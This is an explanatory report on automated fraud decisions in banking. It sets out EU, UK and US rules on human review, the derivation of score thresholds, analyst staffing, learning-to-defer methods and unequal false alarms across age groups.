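This condition is weak because it appears only in a recital. Articles 51, 65, 69 and 83 do not mention solely automated decisions. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a rule that the articles lack. The articles provide some safeguards, including notice, reasons and a correction procedure, but do not give the customer a right to have a person reconsider a refused payment.

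A bank can satisfy the stricter reading without settling this argument if it relies on the contract exception for refusals that had to happen in seconds and offers human intervention to any customer who asks. This would cost little compared with discovering years later that thousands of refusals were unlawful.

### Blocked cards and returned money

Article 51 lets a bank block a payment instrument, such as a card, for objectively justified reasons that include suspected fraud. The bank must give the customer the specific reasons, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless the law forbids it. The bank has two business days to assess whether the reasons still hold, and it must unblock or replace the instrument once they no longer do.

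Article 53 of the regulation requires banks to let customers request unblocking at all times. Banks must also provide free human support for these requests, at least during business hours, in an official language of the country where they provide the service. The GDPR's safeguard of human intervention goes further, because it calls for someone who can lift the block, not just explain how to fill in the form. Two business days is also a long time for a traveller whose only card stops working on a Friday evening.

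Some automatic refusals involve no suspicion of fraud. Customers will be able to set their own spending limits, and the bank must not execute a payment that exceeds them. If a customer raises a limit through the app, the increase takes effect after four hours unless they have changed that delay beforehand. The same default delay applies when a customer remotely activates the banking app. These rules also stop some legitimate payments, but customers can see the rules in advance and change them, which they can't do with a fraud score.

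Article 69 also allows the payee's bank to withhold a suspicious incoming payment and return it, and requires it to do so when its reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". Under Recital 90a, this means strong and undisputed evidence with no plausible alternative explanation. The standard is high to discourage banks from dropping customers who merely look risky. A fraud score would rarely meet it, since a score of 0.83 implies that about one in six such payments has an innocent explanation.

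The payee has less protection than the payer. In the May 2025 draft, the payee's bank could postpone a payment for up to two working days, but had to notify both sides so that they could give their views and contest the delay. The April 2026 version replaces this with a quick return of the money. The payee's bank informs the payer's bank, which informs the payer, but Article 69 does not require anyone to notify the payee. A landlord whose bank sends back a legitimate deposit may first hear of it from the tenant, and would have to rely on the GDPR for any right to a review.

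### How liability will push the thresholds

The regulation makes missed fraud more expensive for banks. If a bank had justified reasons to suspect a payment and did not suspend it, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. The bank must prove that it complied. Banks must also refund consumers deceived by a criminal posing as their own bank. The Portugal Brief explains that the bank has 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, and that the rule does not cover criminals who pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers.

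An honest customer whose payment is stopped by the bank has no comparable remedy. Article 65 treats a refused order as one the bank never received for the purposes of the rules on late and failed payments. A customer who loses a flat because the bank refused the payment would therefore probably have to seek compensation under national contract law, and would need to order the payment again even after successfully challenging the refusal.

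This is a considerable shift, because customers bore most of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. It gives banks a reason to lower their thresholds and accept more false alarms. The ban on refusing payments without justified reasons discourages false alarms, and the burden of proof, as worded, covers unjustified refusals as well as missed frauds. But refunds will affect a bank immediately, whereas false alarms will affect it only if customers complain successfully.

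### Opening and closing accounts

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will settle some questions that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves open. From 10 July 2027, its Article 76(5) allows banks to make decisions by automated means, including AI, on three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank collected through its required customer checks. The customer must be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities. Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention", which here means that a person takes part in the decision itself, not that someone reviews it later at the customer's request.

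Those decisions include starting, refusing or ending a customer relationship, and increasing or reducing the bank's checks on a customer. They also include carrying out or refusing an "occasional" transaction, which is one for somebody who is not an established customer, such as a cash remittance at a counter. A single transfer by an account holder is not on the list. The bank could therefore still refuse the €1,800 transfer automatically, but it could not close the customer's account based on the same score without involving a person.

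The burden is heaviest at account opening. With the error rates of the account-opening model described earlier, a bank that received 100,000 applications would flag about 5,500, and employees would have to take a real part in each refusal. Read literally, the provision also covers the 94,500 acceptances, which would make it hard to let customers open accounts on a phone in minutes. Supervisors may accept lighter involvement for clearly acceptable applicants, but a bank can't assume this.

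A bank that closes an account because of fraud would have a weak argument that the anti-money-laundering rule is irrelevant, because fraud and money laundering overlap in law. Recital 86b of the payment regulation treats fraud as one of the crimes whose proceeds can be laundered, so the duties to report suspicious transactions and to refrain from executing them also apply to suspected fraud. It is simpler and safer for the bank to have a person decide every closure based on suspicion.

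### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A model that scores card payments or transfers does not assess creditworthiness anyway, so the exception matters more to lenders that screen loan applications for false identities.

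Because a fraud model is outside the Act's high-risk class, its supplier does not have to meet the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging and a design that lets people oversee the system. The bank does not have to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before using it or assign competent people to oversee it. The customer cannot use the Act's right to an explanation of the model's role in the decision. The exclusion is understandable, since detailed duties could slow the response to criminals who change their methods every week. But the result is odd, because a person refused a loan because of a credit score has protections under the Act that a person refused the same loan because of a fraud score does not.

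The exclusion depends on what the bank uses the system for. If a lender finds that its fraud score also predicts missed repayments and starts using it to predict them, the system is assessing creditworthiness. A fraud-detection system can also fall into another high-risk class, as it would if it analysed callers' voices to infer their emotions.

The AI Act's exclusion does not affect the GDPR, so for most fraud models, Article 22 and the payment rules are the main source of any duty to involve people. A bank that has read only the AI Act could wrongly conclude that it has no such duty.

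### The United Kingdom

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These allow fully automated decisions with a significant effect by default, instead of prohibiting them. A firm may rely on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, so long as it provides safeguards, and doesn't have to show that a contract made automation necessary.

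Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated when no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. Article 22B keeps most of the old restrictions for special categories of data. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the firm to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement or as a significant effect.

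Article 22B also bars a firm from taking a solely automated significant decision that relies, even in part, on "recognised legitimate interests", a legal basis created by the 2025 Act. Fraud teams might otherwise rely on this basis because it lets a firm use data for certain listed purposes, including preventing crime, without weighing its interests against the individual's. A UK bank that wants software to freeze accounts therefore needs another basis, most likely the ordinary legitimate interests test, which requires that weighing.

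British banks also have more time than EU banks to look into a suspicious transfer. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer can delay the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them, unless the law prohibits this. The extra days make human review easier to arrange, but they also make a hold more likely to have a significant effect and so trigger the safeguards.

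The UK approach suits a bank that is confident in its reviews. In the EU, a bank may have to defend its choice to automate even if every customer who complained got a prompt and fair review. In the UK, disputes will mostly be about the review itself, and the right to a review does little for customers who never learn they have it.

### The United States

US federal law gives people no general right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. It has separate rules for credit, consumer reports and electronic transfers, so a customer's protection depends on which of them cover the bank's action.

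The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an application to give the main reasons, or to tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be specific, even if the lender used a complicated model. But the rules generally do not treat refusing to authorise a purchase on an existing credit card as a denial of credit, so a customer whose card is declined in a shop gets no such notice.

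The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a firm turns someone down because of information from a consumer reporting agency. These agencies include specialists that record misused and closed bank accounts, so the Act provides some of the protections that EU law provides for shared fraud markers. The firm must name the agency and tell the person that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The agency must investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. The firm must also say that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. A person refused an ordinary bank account may get the report but not the reasons for the refusal, because the duty to give reasons for refusing credit does not apply. In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice tried to close a very similar gap.

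The Electronic Fund Transfer Act deals mainly with money that has left the account. If a customer reports an unauthorised or incorrect transfer, the bank must investigate, normally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, provide the documents it relied on. This process is closer to a real review than anything in the other two laws, though it does not require a person to conduct it. The Act is of little use to a customer like the one with the deposit, who is complaining that the money never left.

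### The rules by action

The table covers actions that significantly affect the customer. The second column combines the GDPR with the payment regulation, which should apply from late 2028, and the third gives the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation's additional rule on automated decisions.

| Action by software alone | EU: GDPR and payment rules | EU: anti-money-laundering rule | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
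| Suspending an ordinary transfer | Yes, on justified suspicion; the bank must try to contact the payer | No person required | Yes, with safeguards; up to four business days | No general right to review |
| Refusing an ordinary transfer | Doubtful, since a person has time to decide; reasons and a correction procedure required | No person required for an account holder | Yes, with safeguards | No general right to review |
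| Refusing an instant transfer | Yes, with reasons within ten seconds and human intervention on request | No person required for an account holder | Yes, with safeguards | No general right to review |
| Blocking a card | Yes, with reasons, reassessment within two business days and human support | No person required | Yes, with safeguards | Usually no notice of reasons for one declined purchase |
| Freezing an account | Yes at the start; hard to justify once staff could have reviewed it | No person required unless it amounts to ending the relationship | Yes, with safeguards | No general right to review |
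| Rejecting an application | Possible under the contract exception | No; a person must take a real part | Yes, with safeguards | Reasons if it is for credit; notice and dispute rights if a consumer report was used |
| Closing an account | Hard to justify | No; a person must take a real part | Yes, with safeguards | Notice and dispute rights if a consumer report was used |

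## Choosing which cases the model may decide alone

The law limits which actions software may take alone, but it doesn't set score thresholds or staffing levels. The designer has to decide where to put the thresholds, what the system does at each score level, which cases go to people, and what happens to a case when no reviewer is free. The last of these choices can determine the outcome of most cases on a busy night.

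### Score bands and reversible actions

According to Deng's *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), fraud teams rarely use a single threshold. They may approve payments with low scores, send those with middling scores to an analyst, and block those with high scores. These ranges are called score bands. The bank in the running case has three. It executes payments that score up to 0.40, asks for an extra identity check on those up to 0.80, and refuses the rest.

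Its middle band is weak because an identity check does nothing against a scam in which the real customer is ordering the payment. It would be better to choose the action for each band by asking which mistakes the bank could still undo. The bank cannot recall an instant transfer once the money has arrived, but it can release a held payment, and if it does so in time the customer suffers only a delay. The same reasoning applies to accounts. If a bank suspects a stolen login, it can stop payments to new payees but leave standing orders running, so the customer's rent is still paid.

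A reversible action can still do harm if it lasts long enough. Under the rules of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the payer's bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, while the payee's bank may block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours. A half-hour delay is a nuisance for most people, but three days without an expected payment can mean missed rent. A bank could hardly justify that harm by saying it later released the money.

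### Deriving the threshold

Suppose for now that the bank can only execute or refuse. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank executes a fraudulent one, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest one. Executing costs *p* × *L* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. The bank should therefore refuse when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as refusing when *p* is above

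*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *L*).

For the deposit, *L* is €1,800. If a wrongful refusal costs €200 on average, *p*\* is 200 / 2,000, or 0.10. The payment scored 0.83, so executing it would have cost €1,494 on average and refusing it €34. On these figures the bank was right to refuse, although the customer was honest.

The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities. If a model assigns a 10% probability of fraud to payments of which only 5% are fraudulent, the bank will refuse many payments it should have executed.

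*C* is much harder to estimate than *L*. A wrongly refused customer who pays another way an hour later has lost very little, but one who loses a flat as a result may have lost thousands of euros. If *C* equals the payment, *p*\* rises to 0.50. The bank's actual threshold of 0.80 would minimise costs only if a wrongful refusal cost €7,200, four times the payment.

Published work on fraud detection often leaves out the harm to the customer. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) assign every alert, right or wrong, a fixed administrative cost for investigating the payment and contacting the customer. They treat a payment as fraud when its probability of being fraudulent exceeds that cost divided by the payment amount. In their example, a €1,000 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, so approving it costs €100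 on average, while handling an alert costs €10, and they conclude that the bank should treat the payment as fraud. With the same €10 cost, the threshold for the €1,800 deposit would be 0.0056, about one-eighteenth of 0.10. More than 99 in 100 customers at that threshold would be honest.

A €10 charge is reasonable if an alert leads only to a phone call. It is far too low if the bank refuses the payment and the customer bears the consequences. Höppner and colleagues say that a bank could replace the fixed cost with one that reflects the friction a customer experiences. But it is common to count only the bank's cost of handling the alert. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) prices a false alarm at the administrative cost of investigating it, and *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes a model that uses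 the cost of contacting the cardholder.

Some banks cap the false-alarm rate to avoid putting a value on harm, but the cap still implies one. For the account-opening model described earlier, a cap of 5% led to a threshold of 0.051, which the formula converts to a *C* of about one nineteenth of *L*. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) explains such caps by the business a bank loses when it annoys honest people. *Turning the Tables* (2022), which introduced the data behind that model, says that a successful fraudster quickly uses up the account's credit line or receives illicit payments through it. The cap therefore implies that refusing accounts to nineteen honest people is about as bad as opening one for a fraudster. A bank should at least have to record that ratio, even if it might be able to defend it.

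Even a well-chosen *p*\* doesn't determine when a bank may legally refuse a payment. If *p*\* is 0.10, nine in ten customers at that threshold are honest, and a court could well doubt that the bank has the objectively justified reasons that the new EU payment rules require.

### How a hold moves the thresholds

The bank's third option is to hold a payment for a person to check. Suppose this costs €20, counting the analyst's time and the customer's wait, and the analyst is always right. Holding is then cheaper than executing when *p* × 1,800 exceeds 20, and cheaper than refusing when (1 − *p*) × 200 exceeds 20. The bank should therefore hold every payment with *p* between 0.011 and 0.90, including the deposit.

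Analysts make mistakes, though. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix and assumes that analysts stop 55% of the scams they review and wrongly refuse 3% of honest payments. No public data supports these rates, but they illustrate how much depends on the quality of review.

| What the bank can do | Execute | Hold for a person | Refuse at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute or refuse only | Up to 0.10 | – | Above 0.10 |
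| Hold, with perfect review | Up to 0.011 | 0.011 to 0.90 | Above 0.90 |
| Hold, with the simulated analysts | Up to 0.026 | 0.026 to 0.17 | Above 0.17 |

With the simulated analysts, a payment that scores 0.83 falls well inside the refusal band. So many payments at that score are fraudulent that a hold would cost more than a refusal even if analysts let through only one fraud in a hundred. If *C* is €7,200, however, a hold costs less than a refusal even with analysts who miss nearly half the scams, at about €730 on average compared with more than €1,200.

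A designer can therefore use average costs to justify human review of high-scoring cases only if the cost assigned to a wrongful refusal is realistic for large, urgent payments. For ordinary transfers, the duty to suspend the payment and contact the customer first partly removes the designer's choice. The customer's answer should also make the analyst more accurate, which the table does not account for.

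### A day's alerts

Score bands are of little use if the middle band contains more cases than the staff can review. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.2% of the 999,000 legitimate payments.

| | Payments |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent and flagged | 800 |
| Honest and flagged | 1,998 |
| Total flagged | 2,798 |
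| Precision | 28.6% |

At five minutes a case, the bank needs about 233 hours of review a day, or 31 analysts who each spend seven and a half hours on cases. It would have to employ about 44 analysts to cover days off.

False alarms account for most of that work, so the workload falls much more slowly than the fraud rate. If only 20 payments in a million were fraudulent, as with European bank transfers, the model would flag 2,016 payments instead of 2,798, and 2,000 of them would be legitimate. The bank would still need 22 analysts, who would find fraud in fewer than one case in a hundred.

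The five-minute review time is the least certain number in the example. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates that about 255 alerts a day require 12 to 14 analysts, or roughly 20 alerts each. Laundering cases take more investigation than a single suspicious payment, but if a fraud review that includes a call to the customer took 20 minutes, the bank in the example would need 124 analysts on duty.

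A large bank can therefore have analysts review every alert, although this is expensive. However, no analyst can review an instant transfer within the ten-second limit, so full review can cover only payments that the bank is allowed to hold.

Suppose the bank has ten analysts. They can review 900 cases, and the system's default decision applies to the other 1,898. If the analysts pick cases at random, about 543 of the rest are fraudulent and 1,355 are honest. Releasing them all would let 543 frauds through, while refusing them all would stop 1,355 honest customers. If every payment were for €1,800 and every wrongful refusal cost €200, releasing would cost about €977,000 a day and refusing about €271,000. An understaffed bank therefore has a financial incentive to refuse customers whose cases nobody has read.

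The bank can do better by choosing which 900 cases to review. Human review helps most where the software's best choice is still expensive, which is close to *p*\*. In the running case, the cheaper automatic action costs €180 on average at a score of 0.10, €100 at 0.50 and €34 at 0.83. A rule that saves the most money would therefore put the customer with the deposit near the back of the queue, even though that customer could lose a flat and may have a legal right to a review.

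The rule for sending cases to people needs two parts. The first sends analysts every decision that requires a person whatever the score, such as closing an account or rejecting an application under the EU's anti-money-laundering rules from July 2027. The second assigns analysts' remaining hours to the cases where review prevents the most harm. A bank that uses only the second part will save money but break the law on its most serious decisions.

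### When nobody is free

If no analyst reviews a payment before its timed hold expires, the system must release the payment, refuse it or extend the hold. In the PixSim simulation, the system releases the payment when the 30- or 60-minute hold expires, which protects honest customers but gives fraudsters a reason to attempt fraud when analysts are busiest.

How often held payments go through unreviewed depends on the analysts' schedule as well as the size of the team. Zeimarani and colleagues compared two schedules with the same total analyst hours. When they spread the hours evenly over the day, 52% of held payments went through unreviewed. When they matched the hours to when payments arrive, the share fell to 2% without more staff or a better model.

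They also tested the effect of having fewer analysts. One rule held payments above a fixed score and refused those above a higher one. Another raised the score needed for a hold as the queue grew longer. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-based rule. With three analysts, the losses were about equal, at 32% and 31%, but 77% of holds under the fixed rule expired unread, compared with 12% under the queue-based rule. A customer whose hold expires has waited half an hour for a review that never took place, so a bank that is often short of staff has good reason to hold fewer payments and review the ones it holds.

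These numbers come from a simulation in which every bank in the country uses the same rule and the time and accuracy of each review are assumed. The direction of the staffing results seems reliable, but the exact percentages may not be.

In the simulation, automatic refusal also became dangerous when the researchers degraded the model enough. So many payments received the maximum score that the fixed rule refused 422,800 honest transfers in 20 days, up from about 400 with the original model. The harm to honest customers was about seven times the value of the fraud at stake. A bank can protect its customers from this by limiting automatic refusals per hour. Once the system reaches the limit, it switches to short holds and alerts an engineer.

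The fallback should also depend on the payment. For an ordinary transfer, the bank can keep the hold until shortly before the payment falls due and put the case at the front of the morning queue. For a small purchase, it can release the money and accept the risk. For an account freeze, it can let essential payments through until somebody reviews the case. In each design, a shortage of staff leads to a milder action, the opposite of what a bank would do if it followed the cost figures for the 1,898 unread cases.

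### Evidence before automation

A high score shows that the model is confident, but it isn't recent evidence that such scores are right. To get that evidence, Deng proposes that the bank pick a random sample of the payments in a score band, have people check them and wait for the outcomes. The bank then calculates how high the band's true error rate could plausibly be. If that figure is below a limit set in advance, software may decide the band's payments on its own. Otherwise people keep deciding them.

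Deng simulated these checks on two public datasets of card and online payments and one of Bitcoin transactions. When at most 5% of blocked payments could be honest, the test authorised automatic blocking only on the Bitcoin data. Automatic approval passed far more easily. On one day in the online-payment data, the record contained 85 errors in 6,643 completed checks. The error rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system approved 2,777 payments alone and left the other 490 for people to decide.

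It is hard to authorise the model to block payments alone, partly because few payments score high enough to be checked. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of refusals are wrong, a bank would need to check at least 59 refusals and find no mistakes, and more if it tests several thresholds at once. The bank in the running example would be unlikely to pass, since 17 in 100 payments that score 0.83 are honest. Checking a refusal also takes more work than checking an approval, because no later fraud report can show whether the refusal was right, so somebody has to contact the customer.

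The evidence also becomes outdated. When Deng allowed for the error rate to rise each day by 2.5% of the limit, the share of online payments that software could decide alone fell from 84% to 5%. Nobody can determine the right allowance from the data because the newest outcomes have not arrived, so a risk manager has to choose and justify one.

Checking a larger random sample of payments reduces the total number of reviews only up to a point. In the online-payment data, with outcomes arriving after three days, people had to review 27% of all payments when the random sample was 5%, 23% when it was 10% and 38% when it was 30%. None of these rates would be practical at a bank with a million payments a day, where even 23% means 230,000 reviews. A large bank could use a much smaller sample, since one payment in a thousand would still give it a thousand checks a day. It would still have to sample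 more heavily among the rare high scores, which lead to refusals.

### Learning to defer

Rejection learning, the simplest rule for passing cases to people, sends them any case where the model has low confidence. That can waste an analyst's time, because a case that is hard for the model may be hard for a person too. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate how well a person would do.

Suppose an analyst has time to review only one of two cases. On the first, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the analyst 60%. On the second, the model has a 70% chance and the analyst 95%. Rejection learning sends the analyst the first case because the model's confidence is lower. Learning to defer sends the second because the analyst's review raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points, compared with five for the first.

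Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, extended this idea to a team with limited hours. Their method, DeCCaF, has three steps:

1. A first model learns from past outcomes how likely each application is to be fraudulent, and therefore how likely the software is to be right about it.
2. A second model learns from the analysts' past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a case of that kind. It needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is what a bank normally has.
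3. A solver takes a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, and searches for the allocation with the best expected result that gives no analyst more cases than they can handle.

The first model trains on all the alerts, including those that will go to analysts. Some other methods let the software specialise in the cases it will decide itself. Leitão and colleagues point out that this makes the system fragile, because if the analysts become unavailable, the software has to decide cases it never learned to handle. A bank that needs the software as a fallback when analysts are unavailable should avoid these methods.

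Both this work and the main test data come from researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. They released the data as FiFAR, which contains the account applications described earlier together with decisions by 50 synthetic analysts. Some analysts depend heavily on the model's score, some look at only a few facts, and some are especially likely to reject older applicants. The researchers created 300 test scenarios by varying the make-up of the team, the number of absent analysts and the share of cases that people could take.

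Alves and colleagues found that, on mixed teams, matching cases to analysts worked less well than assigning them at random. They scored each approach by its errors, counting a false alarm as about one nineteenth of a missed fraud. The model alone scored 918. Rejection learning with random assignment lowered the score to about 755. Two methods that tried to match cases to analysts lowered it only to about 780, perhaps because the data held too few frauds to learn which analysts were good at spotting them. Matching did better with teams whose members behaved in simpler ways.

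The winning design also automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores and sent the next highest to analysts. The anti-money-laundering rule on rejections will stop EU banks from using the design in that form.

DeCCaF did better in its own tests. Alves and colleagues tested it with teams of nine synthetic analysts in six scenarios that differed in the number of alerts and the relative cost of errors. It cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the alternatives in five scenarios. In a typical scenario, counting a missed fraud as 1, the cost per hundred alerts was 4.79 for rejecting every flagged application, 4.58 for the software alone, 4.0 for random assignment across the team and 3.4 for DeCCaF. Simply involving people thus accounted for nearly half of DeCCaF's improvement over the software alone. In the sixth scenario, where false alarms were cheapest,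 DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

All these results come from simulated analysts. The researchers took the correct answer for each application and flipped it with a probability that depended on the facts of the case and the model's score. In the DeCCaF tests, they also built each team so that its analysts would, on average, do better than rejecting every alert. They therefore assumed that people help, and measured how much more they help when software assigns the cases well. Real analysts may be less predictable, and a bank should run its own trial before it relies on the 8.4%.

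A trial would have to keep assigning some cases to analysts at random. Alves and colleagues warn that otherwise the best analyst gets the hardest cases and begins to look like the worst. The bank would then have no fair way to compare analysts.

### Reviewers get tired

At five minutes per case, an analyst in the day's-volume example decides 90 cases in a shift. The methods above assume that the ninetieth decision is as good as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has handled and models the person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up and then falling. It also accounts for how each case it hands over will make the person slightly worse at the next ones.

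Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated reviewers on four sets of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They averaged accuracy over every possible split of the work between software and people. FALCON scored 74.0 on the everyday objects, three points above the next best method, and led by about one point on the tissue slides. When the simulated reviewers tired quickly, its lead on the everyday objects grew to between four and five points. FALCON also led when the researchers used a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists reading breast scans, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings without a break.

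Nobody tested FALCON on fraud cases, which take longer to review than images and may tire people differently. When the reviewer is exhausted, FALCON gives the case to the software. A bank cannot legally do that with a decision that requires a person, so it has to find another analyst or make the customer wait. For those cases, limiting consecutive reviews and giving analysts breaks and a change of task is simpler and probably better.

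### Unequal false alarms

A threshold that looks acceptable for customers as a whole can still flag honest customers in some groups much more often than in others. The natural measure is each group's false-alarm rate, the share of its honest customers whom the system flags. Researchers often divide the lowest group rate by the highest. A ratio of 1 means that honest customers in every group are equally likely to be flagged, and 0.33 means that those in one group are about three times as likely to be flagged as those in another. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), which uses more than 500,000 real applications to a bank, calls equal false-alarm rates across groups predictive equality.

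Comparing refusal rates between groups would mislead when some groups have more fraud than others. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022) argues that if fraud is more common in payments from one country than from another, a firm could equalise refusal rates only by letting fraudsters through or by declining genuine customers. Comparing the share of fraud caught in each group isn't enough either, because it doesn't count the genuine customers who are declined.

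A bank needs a lot of data to measure the ratio reliably. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a group with 5,000 honest payments produces about ten false alarms, and chance could easily make it seven or thirteen. The bank also has to know which payments were honest, and it often doesn't know this for the ones it refused. It may not hold data on ethnicity or religion. Age is easier to check because every bank has dates of birth.

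That may be why the best evidence from banking concerns age. In the artificial FiFAR applications, the model alone was about three times as likely to raise a false alarm on honest older applicants as on those under 50 (a ratio of 0.33). *FairGBM* (2022) describes real applications to a large European bank, where the fraud rate varied with age. It tries to balance false alarms between age groups while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% or below.

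The evidence on ethnicity is about money-laundering checks and doesn't include false-alarm rates. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch group that campaigns against automated risk profiling, collected official criticism of banks in a submission to the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. The submission quotes the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, as saying that research has shown financial institutions sometimes discriminate against members of the public. These findings give a bank reason to measure its own fraud system, but they don't provide a figure to compare it with.

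Raising a threshold can reduce false alarms for every group while widening the relative gap between groups. Suppose 3% of honest older customers and 2% of honest younger ones score above 0.40, while 0.3% and 0.1% score above 0.80. If the bank raises its threshold from 0.40 to 0.80, the difference between the groups' false alarm rates shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.2, but the ratio of the younger group's rate to the older group's worsens from 0.67 to 0.33. A bank that reports only one of these measures can make the same change look like progress or discrimination, so it should report both, along with the number of people affected.

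Sending uncertain cases to people can also widen the accuracy gap between groups in the cases the model still decides. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this can happen when a model declines to decide its least confident cases, even though its average accuracy on the rest generally rises. The risk was smaller for models that started out equally accurate across groups.

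The people who take over the cases may also be biased. In the FiFAR tests, rejection learning cut the cost of errors but lowered the age ratio from 0.33 to about 0.29. With a team of the analysts designed to be unfair, the ratio fell as low as 0.19, so honest older applicants faced about five times the risk. One method that matched cases to analysts raised the ratio to as much as 0.37, because it had learned that analysts made more false alarms about older applicants. However, this method made more costly errors overall than random assignment did. A bank that chose its deferral rule on cost alone would have picked the one that was harder on older people.

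A separate threshold for each age group would equalise the false-alarm rates directly, but the bank would need a legal justification for treating customers differently because of their age. It can first look for the facts in the record that cause the extra false alarms. If older customers score high because they rarely use the app, for instance, a new device may be weaker evidence of fraud for anyone who seldom logs in. The bank can then retrain the model to reflect that without using age.

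## Reviewing a single case and answering a challenge

A decision involving a human falls outside the fully automated category only if an analyst actually decides the case before the customer is affected. If a person reviews a refusal after the customer complains, the original refusal is still a fully automated decision and still needs a legal ground.

In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns firms not to confuse reviewing a single case with answering a challenge. The Dutch authority calls both human intervention.

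Human involvement before a decision removes the customer's data protection right to a review afterwards. A bank that has a hurried analyst check every refusal before issuing it could therefore leave its customers worse off than a bank that automates refusals and reviews them properly on request. EPIC, an American privacy group, told the ICO that its draft left a "massive loophole" for people who act solely on a system's conclusion. Under the ICO's criteria, such involvement is not meaningful, so the decision would still count as automated. But a customer can't see how the analyst worked, and firms don't always judge themselves accurately. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that when the ICO looked at more than 30 employers, many said their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence often showed no meaningful human involvement.

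### Why setting the threshold does not count

According to the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person has to step in before the firm applies the decision and while the result can still change. That rules out the manager who set the bank's refusal threshold at 0.80, months before anyone ordered the €1,800 payment. Similarly, the ICO doesn't count designing a system as involvement, because it happens too early to change any particular decision.

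The same draft makes an exception for a business that decides in advance which types of payment card it takes and then uses software to accept or reject cards by type. The ICO regards the business as having made the decision. A bank could argue that a person also set the rule "refuse everything above 0.80", but the score is an assessment of the customer's behaviour, and the card rule needs no assessment of the customer. A spending limit that the customer chose fits the exception well. A list of blocked payee accounts is less clear, because somebody or something had to judge each account before it went on the list.

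Checking a sample of refusals is not enough either, since customers outside the sample get no review. On recruitment, the ICO wants human involvement for every candidate, not only the high scorers (*Meaningful human involvement*). A fraud team may instead be tempted to review the doubtful middle scores and let software refuse the highest ones. Those refusals remain fully automated, however well the team reviews the middle scores.

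Some effects also arrive too quickly for anyone to prevent them. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish authority AEPD, gives the example of a person about to take a flight. Where a bank has time, the Dutch authority expects it to wait for human intervention. In a letter of August 2025, the authority asked a government body to ensure that selecting someone as a risk has significant effects only after meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

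### What the regulators ask for

The Dutch authority has written the most detailed guidance. Its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has chapters on people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority published the final version that July and kept the same four factors, according to its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

The UK criteria are not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an advertising report dated 13 November, the ICO still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

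The table compares the Dutch draft, the UK draft and the Spanish text on five working conditions.

| Condition | Dutch authority | ICO | AEPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to reverse | Reviewers may overrule the output and do so when necessary | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | The task is theirs, and the procedure and software let them act in time |
| Competence | Can make the decision itself and broadly understands the algorithm | Understands the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Can evaluate the decision and the factors behind it |
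| Evidence | All relevant factors, including ones the algorithm lacks | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The system's data, the context it left out, and whatever else the reviewer needs |
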